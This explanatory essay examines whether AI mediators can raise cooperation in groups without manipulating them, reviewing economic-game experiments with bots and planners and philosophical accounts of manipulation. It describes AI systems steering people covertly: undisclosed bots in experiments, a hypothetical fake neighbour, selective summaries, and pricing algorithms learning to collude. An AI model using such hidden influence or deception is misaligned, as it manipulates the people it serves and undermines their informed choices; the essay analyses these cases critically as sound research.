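# Can AI mediators raise cooperation among people without manipulating them?

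## What does an AI mediator do, and what counts as more cooperation?

An AI mediator is an AI system placed between the members of a group to change how they cooperate, coordinate or agree. It can be a simple program that plays an economic game alongside sixteen strangers, a chatbot that runs a committee's discussion, or an algorithm that suggests whom people in a network should connect with.

AI can also take part in a negotiation without mediating. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes how negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch classify AI's roles by where the system sits. It can sit in front of a person as their bargaining agent, beside them as a coach, behind a team as support, or between the parties as a mediator. Only the mediator is supposed to work for no single side.

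### Cooperation, coordination and consensus

Studies of AI mediators report three kinds of success, and good news about one of them says little about the others.

Cooperation means giving something up so that other people gain. Villagers who chip in for a shared well are cooperating, even though each would be better off letting the neighbours pay. In a coordination problem, people have no such reason to hold back. Drivers hardly care whether everyone keeps left or right, as long as everyone does the same. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) also counts as coordination cases where people need to make different choices, as when they want to avoid a crowd. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between the ways groups of AI agents can fail, using "miscoordination" when the agents share a goal and "conflict"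 when their goals differ. A mediator may need to give only a hint or a little information to solve a coordination problem, because everyone involved wants it solved. In a cooperation problem, better information may only show people more clearly that they gain by letting others contribute.

Consensus is agreement on words or on a decision, and researchers have to choose how to measure it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked people in groups of three to each divide a budget among three charities, privately. The group then discussed the choice by text for five minutes, and each member divided the budget again. The researchers measured agreement before and after the discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. They rescaled it so that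 perfect agreement scores 100 and chance agreement scores 25. Their main outcome was the change in this score. The score doesn't reflect how well the money is divided, so three people who all move to the same foolish division score 100.

### The public goods game

Most experiments on cooperation use some form of the public goods game. In the standard version, which Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, describe, four people receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the person who gave it. If *g* stands for a contribution, player *i* earns

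20 − *gᵢ* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

Each contributed token therefore returns 0.4 tokens to its giver and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Everyone ends with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. But a player who keeps all 20 while the other three give everything, called a free rider, ends with 44, and the three givers end with 24 each. In a single round, a player earns more by keeping the tokens, whatever the others do.

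Two of the main experiments with AI mediators use a network version, in which players deal only with their neighbours. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed groups of 16 people in an online network where each person had four or five human neighbours on average. In each of 30 rounds, players chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating cost a player $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10, while defecting cost and gave nothing. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used the same amounts over 15 rounds.

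A player with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, receives 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 whatever she does. If she cooperates, she pays 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 and keeps 0.10. If she defects, she keeps the whole 0.30. If everyone cooperated, she would receive 0.40, pay 0.20 and keep 0.20. That is more than the 0 that everyone gets when nobody cooperates, but less than the 0.30 she gets by defecting when three neighbours cooperate.

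| Cooperating neighbours, out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| She defects | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Defecting earns 0.20 more than cooperating in every column, and in general it earns 0.05 more for each neighbour. A cooperator breaks even only when half of her neighbours cooperate too.

A player in this game must also make the same choice towards all her neighbours, so she cannot withhold help from the one defector without also withholding it from the three people who helped her. Where the rules allow it, she can drop her link to the defector instead. A link to a defector costs a cooperator 0.05 a round and brings in nothing, while a link to another cooperator earns her a net 0.05. An algorithm that changes who is linked to whom can therefore change whether cooperators gain or lose, without changing the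 rules of the game.

The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of players who choose the action that costs them something but helps the group in a given round. It measures behaviour, and it can rise even as people become worse off. Suppose everyone has five neighbours and 60 per cent of players cooperate, giving average earnings of 0.15 a round. If the network is then cut so that everyone has only two neighbours, and all players cooperate, the rate rises to 100 per cent but average earnings fall to 0.10.

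### Why cooperation usually decays

Without intervention, cooperation in groups tends to start high and then decline. In the sessions that Shirado and Christakis ran without bots, 65.1 per cent of players cooperated in the first round and 36.4 per cent in the last. McKee and colleagues found a similar decline in networks whose links could not change, where the cooperation rate had fallen to 42.8 per cent by round 15.

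Researchers disagree about why contributions decline. Fischbacher and Gächter asked 140 students in Zurich to state in advance how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. About 55 per cent were "conditional cooperators", who give more when others give more, and 23 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing in any case. Contributions would decline even without the free riders, because conditional cooperators only partly match what others give. If every member of a group expects the others to give 10 tokens and gives 8, they all see an average of 8, expect less next time, and give less than they expect.

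Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, think this credits players with too much fairness and understanding. In the usual experiment, people see both what others gave and what they themselves earned, so researchers can't tell which they react to. In a study of 616 participants in Switzerland, Burton-Chellew and Guérin showed some players only their own earnings and others only their groupmates' giving. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points a round faster among those who saw only their earnings. On this account, many people begin the game confused and gradually learn that giving does not pay. Disappointed givers might start giving again if they met other givers, but people who are learning from their earnings need giving to become less of a loss.

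Neither story fits the best field evidence neatly. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. If a group failed to repay its loan in full, every member lost access to further credit, so each was tempted to pay a little less and let the others cover the gap. Repayment fell month by month, recovered when a new loan began and staff reminded people of their duties, then fell again, faster each time. Borrowers who had been through several loans had presumably learned how the scheme worked. In interviews they talked of growing "relaxed" and "tired of paying". A group loan differs somewhat from a laboratory public goods game because the reward depends on reaching a threshold, but the result suggests that people's attention and effort fade as well as their goodwill.

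Cooperation does not always decline. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds of a game in fixed groups of five. The groups split early into high and low cooperation and seldom converged afterwards. Groups in which about 60 per cent of members gave more than the norm at the start were very likely to finish with high cooperation.

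Cooperation tends to fall on its own, so a mediator that only holds it steady may have helped a lot, and its results should be compared with those of similar groups that had no mediator. The number of groups also matters more than the number of people. Shirado and Christakis had eight groups in each condition, so if groups can settle onto different paths after a few rounds, some of the difference between conditions may be luck.

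### When cooperation hurts outsiders

A price-fixing cartel is also a cooperating group. Each firm helps the others by giving up the extra profit it could make by undercutting them, and all of them do better if nobody undercuts. In a perfect cartel the cooperation rate is 100 per cent, but customers pay higher prices.

Hammond and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for cooperation in settings, such as markets, where it is unwanted. Tsvetkova and colleagues review simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to set anti-competitive prices without communicating, and studies in which better demand forecasts made cartels more stable. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI agents, lists the "boundary problem" of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation among the open challenges. Records of play inside the group will not solve this problem, because the two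 can look identical in them. Evaluators also need to examine who is outside the group and what they lose.

Consensus has a milder version of the same problem. A committee can agree quickly because nobody mentioned an awkward fact, and Parisi and colleagues treat this premature agreement as a fault that a mediator should correct.

### Four kinds of AI mediator

A **bot** here means a program that takes part in a game or discussion as if it were one of the members. It changes the behaviour that other people see around them. The simplest sort cooperates every round, and the aim is for people to copy it. Some of the bots that Shirado and Christakis built went further by offering a human neighbour the chance to make or break a link with another human, an offer the person could ignore. In most sessions, the players did not know that there were bots.

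A **social planner** acts on the links between players or on their payoffs, without playing the game itself. The planner that McKee and colleagues trained sees the whole network and every player's latest choice, then recommends that particular pairs connect or separate. The players decide whether to accept. The planner learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, over many games with simulated people. The planner in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) instead allocates resources to players, who then choose how much to give back. This planner has considerably more power, because players can't refuse a small share the way they could turn down a suggested link.

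A **statement writer** is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that drafts a statement based on what a group's members have written about their views. The draft is meant to be acceptable to the members, who rate it or vote on it and don't need to talk to one another. They have the final say over the draft, but not over which of their opinions it includes or how it is worded.

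A **facilitator** changes the conversation while it is going on. It may summarise, ask questions or manage turns, but it has no vote. Parisi and colleagues compared a facilitator that focused on summaries with one that had a list of common problems, such as drifting off topic or low engagement, and a response to each. Both jobs can influence the discussion. For example, a summary that leaves out one person's point can affect what the group discusses next.

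All four can cause steering, a shift in what the group decides that comes from the mediator, whether or not anyone intended it.

### What a human mediator promises

Professional mediators work under written codes. The best known in the United States is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted jointly. The two standards that matter most here are that the mediator is impartial and that the parties decide for themselves.

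The codes call the second promise self-determination. *Mediators Standards of Conduct* (2026), a later code that borrows from several state courts, defines it as a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes "free and informed choices". Mediators must tell the parties that they may withdraw, subject to the court's rules, and that nobody can force a settlement on them. Mediators also owe the parties honesty. An advocate may exaggerate a little, but a lawyer acting as mediator may not, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, because people rely more heavily on someone they take to be neutral.

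Professional bodies have begun to extend these duties to AI. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) support using AI to lower costs and widen access to justice, subject to safeguards. The Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* is more concrete. It says mediators should disclose the technology, which would rule out a hidden bot. They should also obtain everyone's informed consent and let parties opt out if they are uncomfortable.

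*The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* govern people who settle disputes, not economic games with stakes of a few cents, but one provision bears directly on how researchers build AI mediators. In the Idaho State Bar's text, a mediator must not undermine the parties' self-determination "for reasons such as higher settlement rates". McKee and colleagues set out to build a planner that maximises cooperation, a target much like a settlement rate. Players could refuse its recommendations because the rules of the game allowed it, but the planner's goal did not protect that choice.

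## When does influencing a group become manipulating it?

A mediator exists to influence people, so influence alone can't make it objectionable. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with two clearer cases, rational persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades rationally offers reasons and leaves the decision to the other person, while someone who coerces removes every acceptable option but one. Manipulation can't be defined simply as influence that is neither of these, because much harmless influence is neither as well. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of dressing up for a job interview.

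"Manipulation" usually implies wrongdoing, and here it means influence that is wrong because of how it works on people, whereas "steering" doesn't imply any wrong. A facilitator whose summaries happen to favour one option steers the group, but whether it also manipulates the group depends on which account of manipulation is right. Klenk points out that developers who understand manipulation as hidden influence will look for different problems from those who understand it as social pressure, and will probably build a different product. The first group might add a notice that an AI is present, while the second might make it easier to say no.

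### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) is the most influential account of its subject. It defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". In one example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to work later. She can argue that summer customers shop late, so longer hours will bring more commission. She can also offer overtime pay, or threaten to sack anyone who goes home. The argument and the overtime pay are persuasion, and the threat is coercion. None of these is manipulation, because the staff can see what she is doing and take it into account. But if she has no power to sack anyone, the threat becomes manipulation, because the staff misunderstand how she is influencing them.

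Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how people decide, such as the tendency to overrate whatever comes easily to mind. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion article to *Online Manipulation* by the same authors, makes this part of the definition. *Online Manipulation* strictly requires only that the influence be deliberately hidden.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for his work on "nudges", objects that it is too hard to specify what must be out in the open. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets work partly through disgust, and governments don't explain the psychology to smokers. Susser and colleagues reply that people can rely on reasonable assumptions without being given an explanation, as when smokers guess that health officials want to put them off smoking. The warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to drive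 people from cigarettes to drink. By this test, a bot's influence in an economic game can be hidden even when players see its every move, because players who expect human partners will take its generosity for a person's.

Telling people the truth can also manipulate them. Minnesota once told its residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, hoping that the other 10 per cent would start paying. Susser and colleagues call this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state worded it, because its purpose may have been hidden. A mediator that reports how many members have already contributed sends much the same message.

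Open guilt-tripping is the standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* repeats a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels. He hides nothing, yet he seems to have manipulated her. Susser and colleagues deny this. They argue that if Janice couldn't resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason that she had every chance to examine. This reply defends the claim, but it also implies that a chatbot isn't manipulating anyone if it sends nightly messages to the one household that hasn't paid, saying how disappointed the neighbours are.

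Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether an act counts as manipulation depends on the victim. A salesman has not manipulated a customer who sees through his flattery, so the obvious remedy is to educate customers and leave salesmen alone. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that we judge practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, even if they sometimes fail.

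### Faulty beliefs, feelings and choices

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), looks at the state in which influence leaves a person. In a 1996 paper, he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice. In his view, manipulating someone means trying to make their mental states fall short of these standards. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unfounded suspicion.

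The point about attention matters most for a facilitator, because it could write a summary with no false sentences and still give three paragraphs to a small benefit and half a line to a serious drawback. Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine what counts as faulty. Noggle's 1996 version is based on what the influencer regards as faulty, while others are based on what is in fact faulty. The second version is easier to apply to software, which may not regard anything as faulty.

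Pressure is the main difficulty for this account. When a teenager nags her parents until they buy her a new phone, they know all the facts and feel nothing inappropriate. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that pressure also works by inducing a mistake, because it gets people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure always works this way, and he seems to be right. A villager who pays to stop the messages may have sensibly decided that being left alone is worth the money.

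Susser and colleagues challenge the account with a case in which someone seems to be manipulated without being led into a mistake. Suppose you love martinis, worry about your weight and plan an evening of drinking that you know you shouldn't have. Your friends secretly arrange for you to come across accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, and you stay sober. You believe nothing false and you have chosen well, but you would probably feel manipulated if you found out. Noggle acknowledges a related worry in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that people experience manipulation as a violation and being led into a mistake may be the wrong sort of bad thing to explain why. The case matters because a mediator with a worthy aim is in the same position as the friends.

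### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account focuses on how the influencer chooses a method. *(Online) Manipulation* argues that a person acts manipulatively when she aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method will show the other person any reasons for it. She would have picked the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) renames it indifference, because a good schemer is careful, and looks at the function of the influence instead of the influencer's intention. A website that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whether or not any designer meant it to. The account can therefore cover algorithms without settling whether they have intentions. It can also count giving good arguments as manipulation. Klenk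 borrows the case of a politician who gives voters sound reasons only because she has worked out that doing so will win the election, and he thinks she still acts manipulatively.

This standard is hard for AI mediators to meet. Reinforcement learning trains a planner to make whatever recommendations raise its reward. If the reward measures only cooperation, training does not favour recommendations that help players see why cooperating is worthwhile over those that raise cooperation without doing so.

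The account may well count too much as manipulation. Most sellers don't care whether their methods reveal reasons to buyers, and parents often don't bother with reasons when they want a small child to put on a coat. Klenk accepts that these people manipulate and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That is consistent, but anyone building a mediator then needs a second theory to identify which manipulation is wrong. His example of a well-dressed job applicant is also difficult for the account, because she presumably chose the suit because suits work. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he describes over-breadth as a key remaining challenge, particularly for generative AI.

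### An analysis made for AI systems

Philosophers mostly have human manipulators in mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how an AI system might come to manipulate people without its designers wanting it to. They set out four things to look for (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and explain what is wrong with relying on any of them, but they don't settle on a definition.

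A system has an **incentive** to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can check for this by drawing a causal diagram. A mediator's message changes what a player believes about her neighbours, which affects whether she contributes and therefore the reward. Because the message affects the reward through her belief, the system has an incentive to alter that belief. It may never learn to do so, and the incentive may be harmless. A program that chooses maths exercises, for example, is useful only if it has an incentive to change students' beliefs.

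A system has **intent**, in their sense, if observers can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. It need not be conscious. One sign of intent is that the system changes tactics to keep its influence when circumstances change. Intent distinguishes a pattern of behaviour from an accident, such as a system finding a harmful trick while trying random actions. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent.

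**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent and coerced if they don't. Janice's case is a problem here too, since "coerced" seems too strong for what her father did. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies this framework to European law, treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation that can backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still relies on it, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. A mediator that announced its goal but concealed its methods would not meet that definition.

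**Harm** means leaving people worse off than they would otherwise have been, but it is hard to say what would otherwise have happened. Carroll and colleagues warn against using a person's starting point as the baseline, because people change anyway. Groups do too, and their cooperation usually declines. Harm also isn't clearly necessary for manipulation. Countries that register people as organ donors unless they opt out exploit inertia, arguably for good.

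### One well, four mediators

Suppose ten households can each pay $10 towards a shared well. Each payment makes the well worth $3 more to every household, including the one that paid. A household that pays therefore loses $7 overall, while the other nine gain $27 between them. A mediator wants all ten to pay and could try to achieve this in four ways.

(a) It announces that a donor will refund $8 to each household that pays. Paying now leaves a household $1 better off.

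(b) It recommends which households should dig together. It pairs doubtful households with generous ones, because people tend to give more when those around them give, but it doesn't explain this to the households. They know that its goal is to get the well funded, and they can turn down a partner.

(c) It runs the village meeting and posts a summary. Every sentence is true, but the summary leaves out a farmer's warning that a nearby well dried up last year.

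(d) It joins the village chat under the name of Sam, a neighbour who doesn't exist, and writes that Sam has already paid.

| | Hidden influence | Induced mistakes | Indifference to reasons | Incentives, intent, covertness, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Open refund | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if anything effective would have done | Incentive and intent, but nothing covert |
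| (b) Unexplained partners | Depends on what households assume | Probably not manipulation | Manipulation if chosen only for its effect | Partly covert |
| (c) Selective summary | Manipulation if deliberate | Manipulation | Manipulation if the omission serves to win agreement | Covert, with intent hard to establish |
| (d) False neighbour | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Covert, even if nobody is worse off |

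The refund is the easiest to defend because it gives households a new reason to pay, and the mediator tells them about it. But openness alone doesn't make influence acceptable. If the mediator had openly threatened to cut off the existing water supply, that would have been coercion.

The accounts differ most on the pairing of partners. Susser and colleagues would judge it by whether the households could roughly guess its purpose. If the households think the mediator matches people who live close together, the influence is hidden. On Noggle's account it's hard to find a fault, because a household that gives more after working beside a generous neighbour may have learned something true about that neighbour. Klenk would ask why the mediator chose the pairing, regardless of what the household learned from it.

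Every summary leaves something out, but that doesn't justify leaving out a point because it is inconvenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a comparable case. On a packed train, a man can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. If the farmer's warning was left out by accident, Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation, because nobody meant to hide anything, though the village would still have made its decision without the warning. An evaluator can't tell from a single summary whether an omission was deliberate, so they would need to check whether inconvenient points regularly go missing.

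Everyone condemns Sam, but if all ten households pay, each spends $10 and receives $30 in benefits, so each ends up $20 better off than if nobody had paid. A test for harm alone would therefore miss the plainest case of manipulation in the set. A bot that wrote nothing and contributed a real $10 would deceive people less, but the households would still be responding to what they wrongly believed was a neighbour's decision.

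### What changes in a group

These accounts describe an influencer and a single target. In a group, a mediator can change the result while barely affecting any one member. Suppose 1,001 villagers vote independently on the well, each with a 48 per cent chance of voting yes. The well then has about a 10 per cent chance of winning a majority. If the mediator's framing raises each villager's chance of voting yes to 52 per cent, the well's chance of winning rises to about 90 per cent. Researchers studying individual villagers could easily miss a shift that small.

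The order of business can decide the result without changing a single opinion. Take three equal blocs of villagers choosing between a well, a pump and a tank:

- The first prefers the well, then the pump, then the tank.
- The second prefers the pump, then the tank, then the well.
- The third prefers the tank, then the well, then the pump.

Two blocs out of three prefer the well to the pump, two prefer the pump to the tank, and two prefer the tank to the well. A facilitator can make the well win by holding the vote between the pump and the tank first. The pump wins that vote, then loses to the well. If the first vote is between the well and the pump, the well wins it and then loses to the tank. Everyone votes honestly and nobody believes anything false. The political scientist William Riker called this tactic "heresthetic", or "structuring the world so you can win". On Noggle's account, there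 would be no mistake in any voter's thinking. On the hidden-influence account, the facilitator would be manipulating the voters only if it concealed why it had chosen the order.

Group rules can also make a deception affect people who saw through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry retells a case by Joel Rudinow in which a man who wants a bed on a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The officer believes him and takes him to hospital, where the psychiatrist isn't fooled but has to admit him because hospital rules require it when an officer asks. Majority rule can have the same effect in a village council of nine. If a mediator deceives one swing voter, the decision binds the four members who lost the vote, even if they recognized the deception.

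Cooperation depends heavily on what people expect of one another, so a mediator can also influence a group by changing those expectations. Klenk discusses a wartime example in which Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. Those soldiers knew the promise was false, but the propagandists were counting on white soldiers not to realise they knew. The resulting distrust was enough to weaken the force. A mediator could similarly ruin or save a village's well by changing what households think their neighbours will do, without telling them anything about the well.

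Consent is also harder to obtain from a group. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics. But if seven of a village's ten households invite a mediator in, they consent only for themselves. Although the other three can ignore its messages, they still have to live among neighbours who read them, and perhaps pay for whatever the majority decides. A right to refuse therefore protects a member of a group less than it protects someone using a chatbot alone.

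A village could vote to use the mediator, and a fair vote would give the mediator some legitimacy even among those who voted against it, much as votes do for local taxes. But the mediator would have to stay out of that vote. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, and a similar problem would arise if a village renewed its facilitator's contract after reading the facilitator's own summary of the debate.

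### Do good goals or later approval excuse it?

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but a stronger reason, such as saving lives, can justify it. Getting the answer honestly would still have been better. The mediator in the village has little excuse on this view, because it could have offered the refund.

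Another view is that manipulation is sometimes not wrong. Feints are acceptable in football, where players know to expect them. Researchers who put undisclosed bots in an economic game might claim the same licence for strategy games, but people who sign up for an experiment may have no idea that some of the other players are programs. Cohen goes further, arguing that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it smooths over awkwardness. A facilitator that puts a nervous member at ease before a difficult discussion might be manipulating her in his sense, and it would be perverse to forbid that.

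By contrast, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating people towards a goal they already hold still imposes an end on them, namely that they should reach it. Klenk is similarly strict. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch organisation, quotes him as saying that the manipulator's negligence "is always a failing", even when the target benefits. Renzo's point is especially strong for groups, because members rarely share a goal completely. If one of the ten households needs its $10 for medicine this month, a mediator that treats "the village wants a well" as settled has already overruled that household.

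Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they would like a system to influence them and then, once they have changed, whether they approve. This lets people judge for themselves, but their later approval is hard to interpret because the influence may have produced it. The households that read the selective summary, for example, will probably be satisfied with their well until it dries up. Someone would have to tell them about the farmer's warning before their approval could be informative.

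Even when people give informed approval, they may be approving only the result. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment although a decorator might do it better. He could like the decorator's sofa and still resent not having picked it. They conclude that manipulation can wrong someone who would have made the same choice anyway. In a group, even if nine households approve, the tenth may still have a complaint.

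Critics can also be too quick to see manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against assuming that people are victims of manipulation just because they choose differently than we would. For example, villagers who agree to pay for a well after talking to a chatbot may have agreed because they want one.

### What experiments can find out

Experiments can't show which account is right, but they can supply most of the facts on which the accounts differ. The simplest is whether people were told about the AI, though researchers can reveal that an AI is present without explaining what it does or what they want it to achieve. Another is whether people could refuse, and what consequences they would have faced for refusing.

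It is harder to find out whether the effect depends on secrecy. Researchers can run the same mediator openly with some groups and secretly with others. If the secret version raised the cooperation rate by 20 percentage points and the open version by 5, much of the gain would seem to depend on secrecy, though some of the difference might come from a dislike of machines. A weaker effect after disclosure therefore doesn't prove that the secret version exploited anyone.

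The remaining question is whose goal the mediator served. For a trained system, the best evidence is the reward, because it shows what the designers chose to count. They may have rewarded cooperation, agreement, the members' own earnings or something that mattered only to the operator.

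## Can a few simple bots help people coordinate?

People who share a goal can still fail to reach it if each sees only part of the problem. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether bots could help. They put 20 players in a network and had each pick green, orange or purple. The group succeeded once no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could change colour at any time, but saw only their own colour and their direct neighbours' colours. Everyone earned $2 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank over time and reached zero after five minutes. Nobody gained by letting the others down, so this was purely a coordination game.

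4,000 people played 230 sessions. Thirty sessions had only human players, and in 180 others three bots replaced three people. A bot acted every 1.5 seconds, roughly as fast as a person reacts, and switched to whichever colour was least common among its neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule. Others ignored it 10 or 30 per cent of the time and picked one of the three colours at random, which researchers call "noise". The bots occupied the three best-connected positions in the network, the three least connected, or three chosen at random. Combining the three noise levels (0, 10 and 30 per cent) with the three kinds of position gave nine conditions.

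### How a group gets stuck

*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) describes the smallest network that can get stuck when there are only two colours. It has six players. Ann and Ben are neighbours, and each has two other neighbours. Suppose Ann and Ben are both red and the four outer players are blue.

1. Ann clashes with Ben. If she turned blue, she would clash with two neighbours instead of one, so she stays red. Ben stays red for the same reason.
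2. The outer players clash with nobody, so they have no reason to move.
3. Everyone is making the best choice they can see, and the group has failed.

Suppose Cleo, one of Ben's outer neighbours, turns red by mistake. There are now two clashes instead of one, but Ben has two red neighbours and only one blue, so he turns blue. His remaining blue neighbour then turns red, and the puzzle is solved. If Cleo corrects herself before Ben reacts, the group is stuck again and needs another mistake. Jones and colleagues calculated that six players who start with random colours and never make mistakes get stuck 29 times in 120.

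Mistakes can also come too fast. About a third of random picks match the colour the bot would have chosen anyway, so three bots with 10 per cent noise together make a mistake about every 7.5 seconds. At 30 per cent noise, they make one about every 2.5 seconds, which gives people little time to respond before the next.

People introduce some noise themselves. In the sessions without bots, when players had the opportunity to make a choice that increased the number of clashes, they did so about 4 per cent of the time. Groups did best when their most connected members did this occasionally.

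### One success in nine

The paper's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, lists the result of every session. Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 puzzles, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. For each bot condition, the table shows the median time and how many of the 20 sessions ended in a solution. A median of 300 seconds means that at least half the groups ran out of time.

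| Position of bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 12 solved, 170.6 s | 17 solved, 103.1 s | 10 solved, 298.1 s |
| Random | 9 solved, 300.0 s | 11 solved, 269.1 s | 10 solved, 297.3 s |
| Peripheral | 10 solved, 267.2 s | 13 solved, 159.3 s | 14 solved, 70.6 s |

Groups with bots clearly outperformed groups of people alone only when the bots were central and had 10 per cent noise, which cut the median solution time by 55.6 per cent (p = 0.015). In seven of the nine bot conditions, groups solved a smaller share of puzzles than groups without bots, though none of those seven conditions differed significantly from the control.

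In 20 further sessions, the researchers worked out a full solution in advance and locked three central positions to the colours in that solution. Groups solved 18 of these puzzles, with a median time of 133.1 seconds, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best bots. The bots' result is impressive because they needed to know only their neighbours' colours. Locking three positions without knowing a solution would make the puzzle impossible 62 per cent of the time.

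If the bots made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about 1.5 per cent of comparisons (p = 0.015). But Shirado and Christakis made nine comparisons with the control. If these were independent, the chance of at least one reaching 0.015 by luck would be about 13 per cent, though this is only a rough figure because they share a control group. To guard against such chance results, the researchers first tested whether all the conditions could be identical, and rejected that idea (p = 0.024). However, a large gap between the best and worst bots could produce that result even if no group with bots did better than people alone.

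Some of the other evidence is stronger. The networks varied in difficulty, from 6 possible solutions to 13,824. Adjusting for this lowered the p-value for the central bots with 10 per cent noise to 0.005, which is just low enough to remain significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. The result also fits the theory that a little noise frees a stuck group, and that a well-connected player's noise reaches more people.

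However, the advantage is mostly in speed. A standard test comparing only the number of puzzles solved, 17 out of 20 against 20 out of 30 for people alone, gives p of about 0.2. Across all three positions, groups with 10 per cent noise solved 41 of 60 puzzles, or 68 per cent, almost the same rate as people alone. The results for peripheral bots with 30 per cent noise also show why small samples call for caution. Those groups had the fastest median time in the experiment, yet six of the 20 never finished, and the comparison with people alone gave p = 0.285.

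Slightly noisy bots in central positions probably help with this puzzle, but 20 sessions are too few to tell how much. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups that mix people and AI, still proposes testing whether an AI in a hub position affects a group differently from a person there.

### What the players knew

Players in the main experiment agreed to the use of their data, but nobody told them that some of their neighbours were programs. They could ignore a bot's colour, but they couldn't remove the bot or choose other neighbours. The bots served a goal the players shared and were paid to reach. Assuming the bonus shrank at a steady rate, a player in a typical group with the best bots earned about $1.30 more than one in a typical group without bots.

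The bots also changed how people behaved towards one another. Central bots with 10 per cent noise made well-connected players more willing to try odd colours and players at the edge less willing. Deadlocks between two people became shorter even when neither had a bot as a neighbour. Bots without noise made the people around them more rigid, and bots with 30 per cent noise unsettled the whole network. A right to refuse contact with a bot would therefore not have protected anyone from its influence.

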